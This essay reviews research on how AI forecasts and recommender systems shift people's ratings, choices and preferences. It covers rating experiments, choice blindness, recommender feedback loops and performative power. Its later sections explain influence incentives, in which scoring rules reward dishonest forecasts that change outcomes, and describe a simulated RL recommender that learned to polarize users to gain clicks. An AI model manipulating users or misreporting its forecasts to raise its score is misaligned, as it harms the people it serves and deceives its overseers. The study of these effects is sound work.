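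Predictions affected people's ratings in every display format, but the size of the effect varied. The gap in ratings between high and low predictions was largest with a precise number, at 0.80 stars, and nearly as large with a vaguer number, at 0.77. With rows of stars it was 0.60 or 0.67, depending on whether a number accompanied them, and with graphical displays it was about 0.49. A binary display had the smallest gap, 0.45, perhaps because it gives people less information.

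Jesse Bockstedt writes in *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (2020) that the bias is especially strong when a display focuses on a specific numerical value. The raw gaps fit that description, but the paper's statistical analysis detected a difference only between numerical and graphical displays, not between precise and vague ones. In the paper's second experiment, numerical and graphical displays produced about the same bias when the forecasts were altered. Designers therefore have only a weak reason to prefer graphics.

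### A different rating or a different experience

Some of the sitcom viewers saw the forecast only after the episode, so it could not have affected their enjoyment while they were watching. The gap was still 0.55 points, which was not distinguishable from the 0.70 points in the groups that saw the forecast first. The researchers infer that the forecast probably affects people as they decide what rating to give.

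The 2019 paper's second experiment also suggests that part of the effect is in how people report their preferences. People saw the forecast as a number or a graphic, then gave their own rating in one of those two formats. The gap in ratings between high and low forecasts averaged 0.75 stars when the formats matched and 0.52 when they didn't. The answer format shouldn't change how much someone enjoys a joke, so roughly 30% of the gap in the matched groups seems to come from the act of answering. The remaining 70% could come from a change in how people judged the joke, or from another effect on their answers that doesn't depend on format.

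The ratings in the 2013 paper may therefore show a change only in what people reported, not in the "preferences" named in its title. Spending would be more convincing evidence, and in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues mention earlier research in which recommendations influenced people's economic behavior as well as their ratings. But even a purchase made minutes after a forecast could reflect a brief impulse.

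### False feedback about a choice already made

An assistant can also tell people what they have chosen in the past. Suppose Ana's assistant tells her that in March she said she wanted to leave, when she actually said she wanted to stay. Research on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose, suggests that she might not notice the mistake.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters used a card trick to swap the chosen face for the rejected one. People missed most of the swaps and endorsed a face they had just rejected. People then chose between the same pairs again and rated each face. After a swap, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and their ratings of it rose.

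The best experimental evidence that false information about one's own preference can affect later choices comes from studies that swap the face a person chose for the other one. Older studies found that people value an option more after choosing it, but they may have liked it more all along, in which case the choice revealed a preference without changing it. An existing preference for the chosen face can't explain the effect of a swap, because people shift toward the face they didn't choose.

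There are still reasons for doubt. People are probably more likely to miss a swap when they find two faces about equally attractive, and those are also the choices most likely to reverse on a second try without a swap. An analysis that looked only at unnoticed swaps could mistake this for an effect of the swap. Memory could also explain the result, since someone who believes she picked the left-hand face may pick it again to be consistent or to save effort. The higher individual ratings count against pure repetition, but she might remember those faces as ones she liked. Also, most people have no stake in which of two strangers is more attractive, so the result may not apply to a choice like Ana's, which involves her job, her mother and her lease.

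Researchers have also found choice blindness with choices other than faces. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) invited supermarket shoppers to compare two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples before the shoppers tried their favorite again and explained their choice. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions. It reports that the main finding of earlier work is that many people fail to notice when someone manipulates their stated preferences, even after researchers account for attention, engagement and social effects. These studies are better evidence that people miss the manipulation than that their preferences later change, because a shopper may explain why she likes the wrong jam without having started to prefer it.

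### Believing that an AI has already predicted the choice

A forecast can influence people even when they don't know what was predicted. In three of the four experiments by Naito and Shirado, people chose without being told what the AI had predicted. Two of these used the game with two boxes. The contents of Box B were already fixed when players chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone. Even so, 41 of 100 players gave up the guaranteed dollar when told that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random picker wheel decided the contents. In a second experiment with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave up the dollar with an AI and about 15% did with a random device.

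Across the two experiments, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. About 43% of players in the AI groups gave it up. If Box B had always been empty, everyone could have earned one dollar, but average earnings would have been 43% lower. If it had always been full, everyone could have earned four dollars, but average earnings would have been about 11% lower.

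A player who takes only Box B may reason that if she is the kind of person who does that, the AI will have foreseen it and the box will be full. On this view, her choice is evidence about what the AI has already done. Philosophers have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound, in a debate known as Newcomb's problem. If the AI is right with probability p, whichever option she takes, then taking only Box B yields 3p dollars on average and taking both yields 1 + 3(1 − p). So even a player who accepts the reasoning should expect more money from taking only Box B only if p is above two thirds. Players in the second experiment put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is below that threshold.

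Players who took one box and those who took both also gave similar estimates of the predictions' accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that people who take one box tend to act as they expect themselves to act. Players rarely said they chose an option because they preferred it, which fits the view that the experiment changed their reasoning rather than their desires. Ana could reason similarly if she assumed that the assistant had already predicted her decision correctly and asked herself only what that prediction probably was.

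The effect also occurs when a human expert makes the prediction. In a third experiment, 303 people read stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and an application for freelance work. They chose the option that gave up a sure benefit in 11% of cases when the story mentioned no prediction, 27% when an AI had made one and 37% when a human expert had.

### Value profiles and conversations with chatbots

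Two studies from 2026 use language models that are closer to Ana's assistant, though neither tests her situation directly.

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with an AI companion for about a month. A language model then inferred each person's values from the chats, and participants saw the results and the model's reasons for them in a long interview. The study did not measure whether their values changed, since they completed a standard values questionnaire only once, before they saw the results. The questions they answered both before and after the interview were about AI, and 13 of the 20 were convinced by the end of the study that AI can understand human values.

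Some people in the interviews did seem to change their view of themselves. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country at five out of six. The model gave it two, because he had never mentioned the subject in his chats. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's output. His silence was poor evidence of indifference, but he may still have learned something true about himself. A woman who had rated caring for nature at five also thought the model's score of two was fair, because she did little about it.

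Other participants were unimpressed. One man had said that being wealthy mattered to him, but the model predicted otherwise, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab for lunch. He called the connection "super forced." When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, 15 of 20 thought the chart based on their own answers described them better. Some of the other five chose the model's chart for a good reason, such as having misread questions on the original survey.

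Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured change in people's values but didn't show them a forecast of those values. In their preregistered study, 200 US adults wrote advice about three real dilemmas and completed a values questionnaire after each. One dilemma was much like Ana's, with a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked their current city. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary.

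Compared with people who read the summary, people who chatted moved toward personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the shift came from people rating values such as achievement and power as more important, while their raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell. Liking or trusting the AI did not significantly predict how far people moved, so asking users whether a chatbot has influenced them may not reveal much.

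After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the groups differed by less than 0.1 points and none of the differences was significant. Rahman and colleagues describe the shift as temporary, but the third dilemma was also about a different situation, so the experiment can't show whether the influence faded with time or didn't carry over to a new subject. If a conversation about a job made Ana care more about her career, the effect might disappear while she helped her brother choose a flat and return when she thought about the job again.

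### Resistance

None of these experiments found that people, on average, moved away from a forecast they had seen, but many people moved little or not at all. In the joke experiment, the correlation for each person between how far the researchers had altered a forecast and how far the person's rating drifted ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, with an average of 0.37. With so few jokes per person, someone who ignored the forecasts entirely could get a correlation of −0.27 by chance. The range is therefore better evidence that suggestibility varies than that a few participants deliberately defied the system.

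Cosley and colleagues report that users could detect when a system manipulated its predictions. This ability protects users somewhat against a recommender that is persistently wrong, but less against one that is usually right and occasionally exaggerates. In Naito and Shirado's game, more than half of the players took both boxes even though an AI was predicting their choice, and they often described that choice as independent of the prediction.

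Naito and Shirado also argue that influence can survive repeated failures. In their five-round experiment, when the AI always predicted that players would take both boxes, 31% still took only Box B in the last round. They compare this with 15% in the random groups of their second experiment. But in their first experiment, 26% of players gave up the dollar with a random device, which makes the 31% much less striking. Some of the persistence may come from confusion about the game.

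People may be more likely to defy a forecast that feels like an insult or a constraint. Few people would mind hearing that they will probably enjoy a joke, so experiments with jokes can't show how strongly Ana would react to a software forecast that she would leave her family.

### How long the changes last

Most of these experiments ended within about an hour, too soon to tell whether anyone's preferences had changed permanently. Longer-lasting influence is possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that affected people's reported values four weeks later, and an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. But both were deliberate attempts to influence people, and the chatbot could make arguments, whereas a rating of "4.5 out of 5" alone gives people no reasons they might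 remember later.

On present evidence, a displayed forecast moves ratings roughly a fifth to a third of the way toward it, though much of that shift is probably in what people report rather than what they prefer. The face experiments are better evidence that preferences change, but they tested only weak preferences over a single session. The evidence neither shows nor rules out that a forecast can give someone a new, lasting desire, because the experiments used choices that people had little reason to think about again.

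A convincing test would need people who face a real decision and have no settled view, randomly generated forecasts for some of them, and a follow-up months later. An ethics committee might reasonably object that a random forecast could lead a few of them to make a major life change, such as moving abroad.

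## What happens when a system acts on its forecast

The people in the experiments above saw a forecast and could decide how much to trust it. Users of recommender systems often can't, because they see what the system picked for them but not the forecast behind it.

Suppose Ana starts using a video app, and after a week its predictor estimates that she likes videos about life abroad. The app puts more of them in her feed. She watches many of them, partly because the app shows them to her, and she may grow fonder of the subject. The company then trains the next version of the predictor on her viewing. The new version estimates that she likes these videos even more, so the app fills more of her feed with them. Ana doesn't know about the forecast, so she can't discount or defy it.

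### Three explanations for the same record

After two months, 90% of the videos Ana watches are about life abroad, up from 50%. Her taste may have changed, but the increase could have other causes.

The app may have narrowed her options. Suppose she watches half of the videos it offers on any subject. When it offers 50 videos about life abroad and 50 about other things, she watches 25 of each. When it offers 90 and 10, she watches 45 and 5. Her viewing has become far more one-sided, although she responds to both kinds of video as she did before.

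The record may also be a biased sample, because the company has data only on videos the app has shown Ana. Perhaps the app played her two jazz clips in the first week while she was on a noisy bus, and she skipped both. The predictor then gives jazz a low score and the app stops offering it, so no later data can correct the score, even if she would love jazz.

If Ana now watches 70% of the videos the app offers her about life abroad and still watches 50% of the others, a change of taste is more plausible, although the app may just have become better at finding good videos on the subject. A clearer test would be to offer her a random mix of subjects for a few weeks. If she went back to watching equal amounts of each, the narrower options had probably caused the change in her viewing. If she watched all the jazz videos, the predictor had been wrong about her.

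### Models in which taste moves

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assumes that recommendations change taste directly. In its simulation, a number μ represents a user's interest in an item, and the user clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click changes μ by a small amount δ, and a showing without a click changes μ by −δ.

If δ is 0.01 and her interest is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises her interest by about 0.005 on average. If her interest is −1, she clicks 27% of the time, and each showing lowers it by the same average amount. Small initial differences therefore grow. Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they eventually move arbitrarily far from where they began, and prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the system keeps showing the same items.

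In this model, the recommender mainly controls how quickly a user's interests become extreme. Even random recommendations make them extreme, though slowly. More accurate forecasts can make things worse, because a system that predicts exactly what a user likes can keep showing her those items. In simulations where the system showed five items at a time, every method except random selection quickly narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to five items. Some random exploration usually slows the process, but can also speed it up by revealing which items the user is most susceptible to. The paper's more dependable remedy is to limit how often any item appears, which requires a steady supply of new ones.

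These results depend on δ being positive. If clicking on something makes a person want less of it, δ is negative, and interest moves back toward zero under the same equation. For example, someone who has watched ten tours of foreign flats in an evening may well want to watch something else.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a geometric version of the idea. They represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length one, p and q. Her liking for the item is the product p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After she consumes the item, her new preference points in the direction of

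p + η(p·q)q

where η sets how easily she changes. If she likes the item, her preference turns toward it, and if she dislikes it, her preference turns away. With η = 0.1, an item that she likes only slightly, at 0.1, reaches 0.9 after 32 showings.

Under this assumption, a company that wants high ratings can easily get them by finding any item the user likes a little and showing it repeatedly until she loves it. Her final rating is very weak evidence of how well the item suited her at the start, since hundreds of other items could have ended up with the same rating. Dean and Morgenstern also show that a system with a varied enough catalogue can choose a mix of items that leaves her preferences nearly unchanged.

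### Models in which taste stays the same

Recommendations can narrow what people watch even if their tastes never change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. Each user weighed an item's appeal against its position in a list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it appealed to her more than six times as much.

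A recommender trained only once made similar users' choices slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have, but the effect faded. Retraining it repeatedly on all past choices made users' choices more alike without a corresponding gain in how much they benefited. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had converged most with those of similar users. The result comes from assuming both that people favor items near the top of the list and that the company trains on their choices as if only taste had caused them.

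In any of these models, a company with only viewing records could see people's choices narrow, but it couldn't conclude from this that their tastes had changed.

People may also still be finding out what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is uncertain about her own preferences and learns about them from how much she enjoys what a provider offers. She learns what she likes if the offers are varied enough. If they are too similar, she learns little from each new one, and her opinions can shift or contradict each other even though her underlying preferences are fixed. Ana might become keener on moving because she learned something true about herself from the videos, or because the app never showed her enough of the alternatives.

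Users can also respond by using a platform less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who do this to control how far their opinions drift. In the long run, recommendations in the model no longer directly affect those opinions. This protects only people who notice the drift, which is harder to do when the forecast is hidden.

### A feedback loop in the laboratory

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested a feedback loop with real people, though on judgements rather than preferences. Fifty people briefly viewed sets of 12 faces and said whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

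A new group of people then did the task, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Their initial answers became more biased over time, with the share of "more sad" answers rising from 49.9% before they encountered the network to 61.4% in the last block of trials. When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow.

The network seems to have exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. This is a sensible way to reduce errors, since the more common label is right 53% of the time. A predictor of preferences could do the same. If 53% of users prefer comedies and nothing in the data shows which ones, predicting "comedy" for everybody minimises mistakes, and an app that acts on those predictions will offer everybody comedies. However, people in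 this experiment saw the network's answers, so the experiment is better evidence about training than about hidden influence.

### Evidence from working platforms

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to go to bed. It recruited 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers that it was late, and it raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

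The campaign backfired. During the campaign week, the treated group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their night use was still 3.6% higher. The platform had raised the score of at most one video per person, out of roughly 400 that the average user receives each day, and only 18% of the treated group received a reminder.

Luo and colleagues estimate that night use rose by 93% among people whom the boost caused to receive a reminder. That figure probably exaggerates their proportional change because it compares the increase with average night use across all users, and about a third of the sample never opened the app at night during the experiment. People who were awake to receive a reminder presumably already used the app at night more than average.

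The researchers think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and that when these people responded well to a reminder, it detected a taste they already had and kept recommending related videos. Two findings support this explanation. The types of video that gained most in people's feeds tended to be ones that celebrity fans already saw a lot of, and the changes outlasted the campaign. If this explanation is right, the loop corrected a biased sample rather than creating a new taste.

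The experiment is strong evidence that a tiny intervention can change behavior for weeks, but weaker evidence about why, because the data allow other explanations. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% in relative terms during the campaign and 0.6% afterward, while the share of gaming videos rose by almost 4% in both periods. If the system had detected a new interest in celebrities, it might have been expected to increase the celebrity share more than the gaming share. The recommender also uses the time of day, so people who stayed up later may have received more gaming videos because those do well at night. Treated users watched a higher proportion of what the app offered them in almost every category, which could mean that it chose better videos or that they had become keener on watching.

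In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Netflix, tried to separate viewers' tastes from the effect of the company's recommendations. They statistically modeled the choices of two million users among about 7,000 titles and checked some of the model's predictions against an experiment that randomly altered recommendations. They then compared the chance that a title's target viewers would watch it when Netflix recommended it with the chance that an average user would watch it without a recommendation.

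They attribute 51.3% of that gap to the target viewers' existing interest and 41.9% to a recommendation having a larger effect on them than on other people. Only 6.8% comes from the basic effect of recommending a title to anyone. This share is small, even though they also find that a recommendation triples an average user's chance of watching a title, because that chance is tiny to begin with. For example, if it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and 30 in 1,000 target viewers watch the recommended title, the basic effect accounts for 2 of the 29 extra viewers.

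This suggests that Netflix mostly finds people who are receptive to a title instead of pushing it on everyone. But the analysis can't rule out that Netflix helped make them receptive, because the model estimates preferences from what people watched before, and earlier recommendations influenced that too. If Netflix gave someone a taste for Korean dramas last year, the analysis would count it as existing interest this year.

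A system can change what people see without a measurable change in what they do. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a month-long field experiment on a platform for short-term jobs. The new system clearly shifted recommendations toward active job listings, but there was no detectable increase in how many of those jobs were filled. The paper's simulations suggest that the benefits would come later, as workers gradually added employers to their lists of favorites, but a one-month experiment can't distinguish a delayed effect from no effect.

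### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure of how far a platform can move its users. They define a firm's *performative power* as

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of users, z(u) describes user u under the firm's current conduct, and z_f(u) describes the same user if the firm took action f instead. For each possible action, the formula averages the distance between the two across all users, then takes the largest average. For example, if a video app could choose among three new feeds that would change people's daily viewing by an average of 5, 12 and 20 minutes, its power over viewing time would be 20 minutes.

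An investigator doesn't have to test every possible action, because the effect of any one action is a lower bound on the largest effect the system could have. The sleep campaign gives a lower bound for night use of the Chinese platform, and a deliberate attempt to keep people awake might have had a much larger effect.

How much a firm can gain by steering people depends on its power to influence them. Hardt and colleagues prove that when this power, P, is small, fitting a predictor to existing data works almost as well as choosing one for its effect on people. The possible gain from steering is at most 4LP, where L measures how sharply the firm's loss responds to changes in the data. A firm with a lot of power may gain much more, and training a system to exploit that power is a separate problem.

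They also find that personalisation increases a firm's power and competition reduces it. In their model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can end up with no power. But this part of the paper concerns people who deliberately adapt to a predictor to get a better result, such as video makers who change their titles to rank higher. These people will leave if adapting is too burdensome. A viewer whose taste changes without her noticing has less reason to switch to a competitor.

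*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this power for online search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the researchers collected about 57,000 queries over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by an average of 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. A lower position combined with advertisements or shopping boxes cut clicks by 66%.

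The extension randomly assigned the arrangement for each search, so differences in what people wanted can't explain the drop. Position changed what they clicked, probably without changing their preferences. But if the search engine later trains on those clicks as evidence of what people wanted, the error passes into its next forecast.

Performative power can in principle measure influence on preferences, since z can be anything an investigator can record, such as a person's answer six months later to a neutrally worded question about what they want. Clicks and viewing time are easier to collect, but a system can change them a lot without changing what people want. The average also doesn't show how influence is distributed, since changing 100 people's viewing time by one minute each counts the same as changing one person's by 100 minutes.

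### A month of conversations with an AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that asked people directly about their preferences. Working with OpenAI, the researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The trial involved no forecast, but assigning people a type of topic gave them more of it, as a recommender can.

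Before and after the trial, people said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

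The group with non-personal topics also used ChatGPT for a month and became no more willing to confide in it, so general familiarity with the product can't explain the change in the other groups. The change seems to come from having personal conversations with it.

But the groups already differed at the start. The share of people who would choose an AI was 11 percentage points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, random assignment alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who dropped out or failed to meet its requirements may have differed between groups. The researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences and still found a clear effect, but the adjustment can't remove every difference that uneven dropout may have caused.

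Two shorter experiments in the same paper had similar results. People chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. After a five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held even among people who had originally wanted a human. They also rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, so part of the change probably came from learning what such a conversation is like. But all of these results are self-reports, and none shows whether people confided less in their friends.

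Ana still chooses which videos to watch and whom to confide in. Personal agents, which can write messages and buy things for a user, can take over some choices entirely. If an agent books Ana a trip to see flats abroad and she goes along with it, the company may train its next predictor on the booking as though she had chosen the trip herself.

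## When a predictor is rewarded for changing the person

Suppose Ana's video app always plays the video she is most likely to watch next. Her taste may drift toward life abroad, but this is a side effect, because the app would pick the same video even if her taste couldn't change. Now suppose the company scores the app on how much she watches over a month. The app might then score higher by playing a dreary clip about her home town, which she skips, if the clip changes her taste so that she watches more videos about foreign cities for the rest of the month.

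An *influence incentive* is a feature of training or scoring that gives a system a better score for changing the person. The incentive can exist even if nobody at the company wants the change and the system doesn't understand what a preference is. Distinguishing it from a side effect matters because side effects can go in any direction, while better training tends to make a system better at whatever raises its score, which may include changing people.

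### The best-scoring forecast for people like Ana

A system doesn't have to plan a month ahead to have an influence incentive. A single forecast and an ordinary scoring rule are enough.

Companies often score probability forecasts by squared error. If the forecast is p, each person who says yes adds (1 − p)² to the error and each person who says no adds p². Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means honest reports score best as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If 40 out of 100 people will want the job whatever the assistant displays, the best forecast is 0.4.

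In the earlier example, however, people move 80% of the way from the baseline of 0.4 to the forecast, so the share who say yes is 0.08 + 0.8p. The expected squared error is then

(0.08 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.92 − 0.8p)p² = 0.08 + 0.64p − 0.6p²

The honest forecast of 0.4 scores 0.24, and lower is better. A forecast of 1 scores 0.12 and a forecast of 0 scores 0.08, the best score available. The assistant therefore does best by telling everyone that they wouldn't want the job. The number of people who want it then falls from 40 to 8, and the forecast is still inaccurate because those 8 people want the job.

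To see why, split the expected squared error into two terms, where f(p) is again the share who say yes:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The term (p − f(p))² measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The term f(p)(1 − f(p)) measures how divided people are, and it is zero if they all give the same answer. When forecasts have no influence, the predictor cannot change how divided people are, so it can improve its score only by being more accurate. Here, a forecast of 0 adds 0.0064 for inaccuracy but reduces the second term from 0.24 to 0.0736.

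The score does not inherently favour staying at home. If 60 people had initially wanted the job, the best forecast would have been 1, and 92 would have ended up wanting it. Squared error rewards pushing a group toward what most of its members already want and away from what the rest want.

Experiments have mostly found response strengths well below 0.8, so the table below repeats the calculation for other values, still with 100 people and a baseline of 40.

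| Response strength | Best-scoring forecast | Say yes | Gap between forecast and answers | Talked out of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.8 | 39.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.35 | 28.3 | 35.9 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 38 |

At the response strengths measured so far, the incentive exists but would change few people's minds. It becomes severe at a strength of about 0.44, where the best-scoring forecast reaches zero. The gap between the forecast and people's answers is a poor measure of the harm. At a strength of 0.95, the best-scoring forecast is off by only two points, less than at 0.2, but it causes 38 people not to want a job they would otherwise have wanted.

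The company's retraining also used squared error, but in the fading version of the example it brought the forecast back to 0.4. Each round of retraining fits the forecast to answers already recorded, without comparing how different forecasts would affect people. The incentive has an effect only if some process selects forecasts by the scores they later receive.

### Changing the scoring rule

Other scoring rules have the same problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the predictor expects to happen once it has made the forecast. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest report scores best when forecasts have no influence. They prove that for every such rule, there are populations in which a dishonest forecast scores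 better than the only honest one.

The proof starts with people who adopt any forecast completely, so that every forecast comes true. Some of these forecasts still score better than others. Under squared error, for example, 0.9 beats 0.5 because people are less divided. For any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, another scores better. The next step is to weaken the influence very slightly, so that only the original forecast still comes true exactly. The scores change very little, so the other forecast still scores better, although it no longer comes true exactly.

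Such populations aren't rare exceptions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if one draws the population's response at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is almost surely no forecast strictly between the extremes that is both honest and best-scoring. For a yes-or-no question and squared error, a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − f(p) = s(p − ½)

where s is how much the outcome moves per unit of forecast. The gap on the left disappears only if s is zero or the best forecast happens to be exactly one half.

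This also limits how inaccurate the best forecast can be. Since p is always within 0.5 of ½, the gap is at most half the response strength, or 10 points when s is 0.2. The paper's general bound multiplies the strength of the influence by a ratio that depends on the scoring rule. If one plots the expected score of an accurate forecast against the forecast, the ratio is the curve's slope divided by its curvature.

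For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make this ratio as small as desired by building the scoring rule from an exponential function. The best-scoring forecast is then nearly accurate, provided the designer knows a limit on how strongly people respond. But the same mistake can lower the score exponentially more when the true probability is near two thirds than when it is near one half, so an AI trained this way might be much worse at forecasting near one half. Paying a human expert by such a rule could mean offering millions of dollars for accuracy in one case and a few cents in the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similar guarantee has this drawback.

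Even a repaired scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive to influence the outcome. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. The repaired rule would make the AI favour either the lowest or the highest, depending on how the designer set it up. The forecast would be roughly accurate, but the AI would still have chosen how likely a run was based on which forecast scored best.

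With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every population whose response to the forecast stays within a given strength. This matters for preferences because people often have more than two options. Ana might take the job, turn it down or ask to start a year later. Other proposed repairs change what the system forecasts or how its training treats its own influence.

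Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated how large the errors might be. They generated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes and found the best forecast under squared error for 948 of them. The forecast and the resulting probabilities were 0.100 apart on average, equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The distance exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These results are weak evidence about how wrong an assistant like Ana's would be, because the simulation involved no people and real responses may look nothing like random linear ones.

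### Selection that rewards influence

Training may never find the forecast that scores best. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve a system's performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the system wouldn't learn that behavior even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. Their main finding is that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

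In very small simulated problems, a predictor can learn to make its future targets easier to predict. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next step. Models trained in the usual way almost never exploited this. The experiment then added population-based training, which runs many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often gave up accuracy in the current step to make later steps easier.

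Training a system on only immediate rewards doesn't reliably prevent this. In another test, an agent played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a full point. The training counted only the immediate reward, so the agent should never have learned to cooperate, but with population-based training it often did.

A standard learning method without any such selection also kept cooperating in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation between successive moves. When an agent that usually repeats its last move cooperates, it probably cooperated on the previous move too, so the method credits the current move with points that the previous one earned.

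They also simulated a news recommender. By design, showing users an article on a topic always made them more interested in that topic, and users grew more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they liked its top article. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders that were less than 60% accurate, it caused less change than ordinary training, so the incentive seems to have affected only fairly capable systems. Moving models between copies of the environment, so that no model benefited from its own influence, removed the effect in the small problems but didn't work well for the recommender.

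A company can create similar selection without a special algorithm. If it runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the highest viewing time, it rewards whatever that version did to its users in that time, even if each version optimized only for the next click.

### Recommenders that look ahead

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system to choose actions that earn a high total reward, often over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine recommenders trained this way with clicks as the reward. A recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which affect what she clicks later. If changing her opinions would raise the total reward, the system can learn to do it. They call this *user tampering*.

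They also give a precise test for whether a system has learned to tamper. The test compares the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations can't affect users' later preferences. If the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the system trained in the real world is exploiting its influence. For Ana's app, the test would show whether changes in her preferences are a side effect or a result of the app's incentive to cause them. Nobody can run it on real users, though, because recommendations do affect their preferences.

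In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. There were five types of user. Users with strong left-wing views, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Whenever the recommender showed partisan users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side. The researchers based this rule loosely on research into polarization on social media.

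The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying which side the user was on. It then mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, though these were unlikely to get many clicks. During the second half, it recommended articles from the user's own side, which by then got more clicks than they would have at the start. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users, but not with centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their views. It used the same strategy on types of user that were not in its training.

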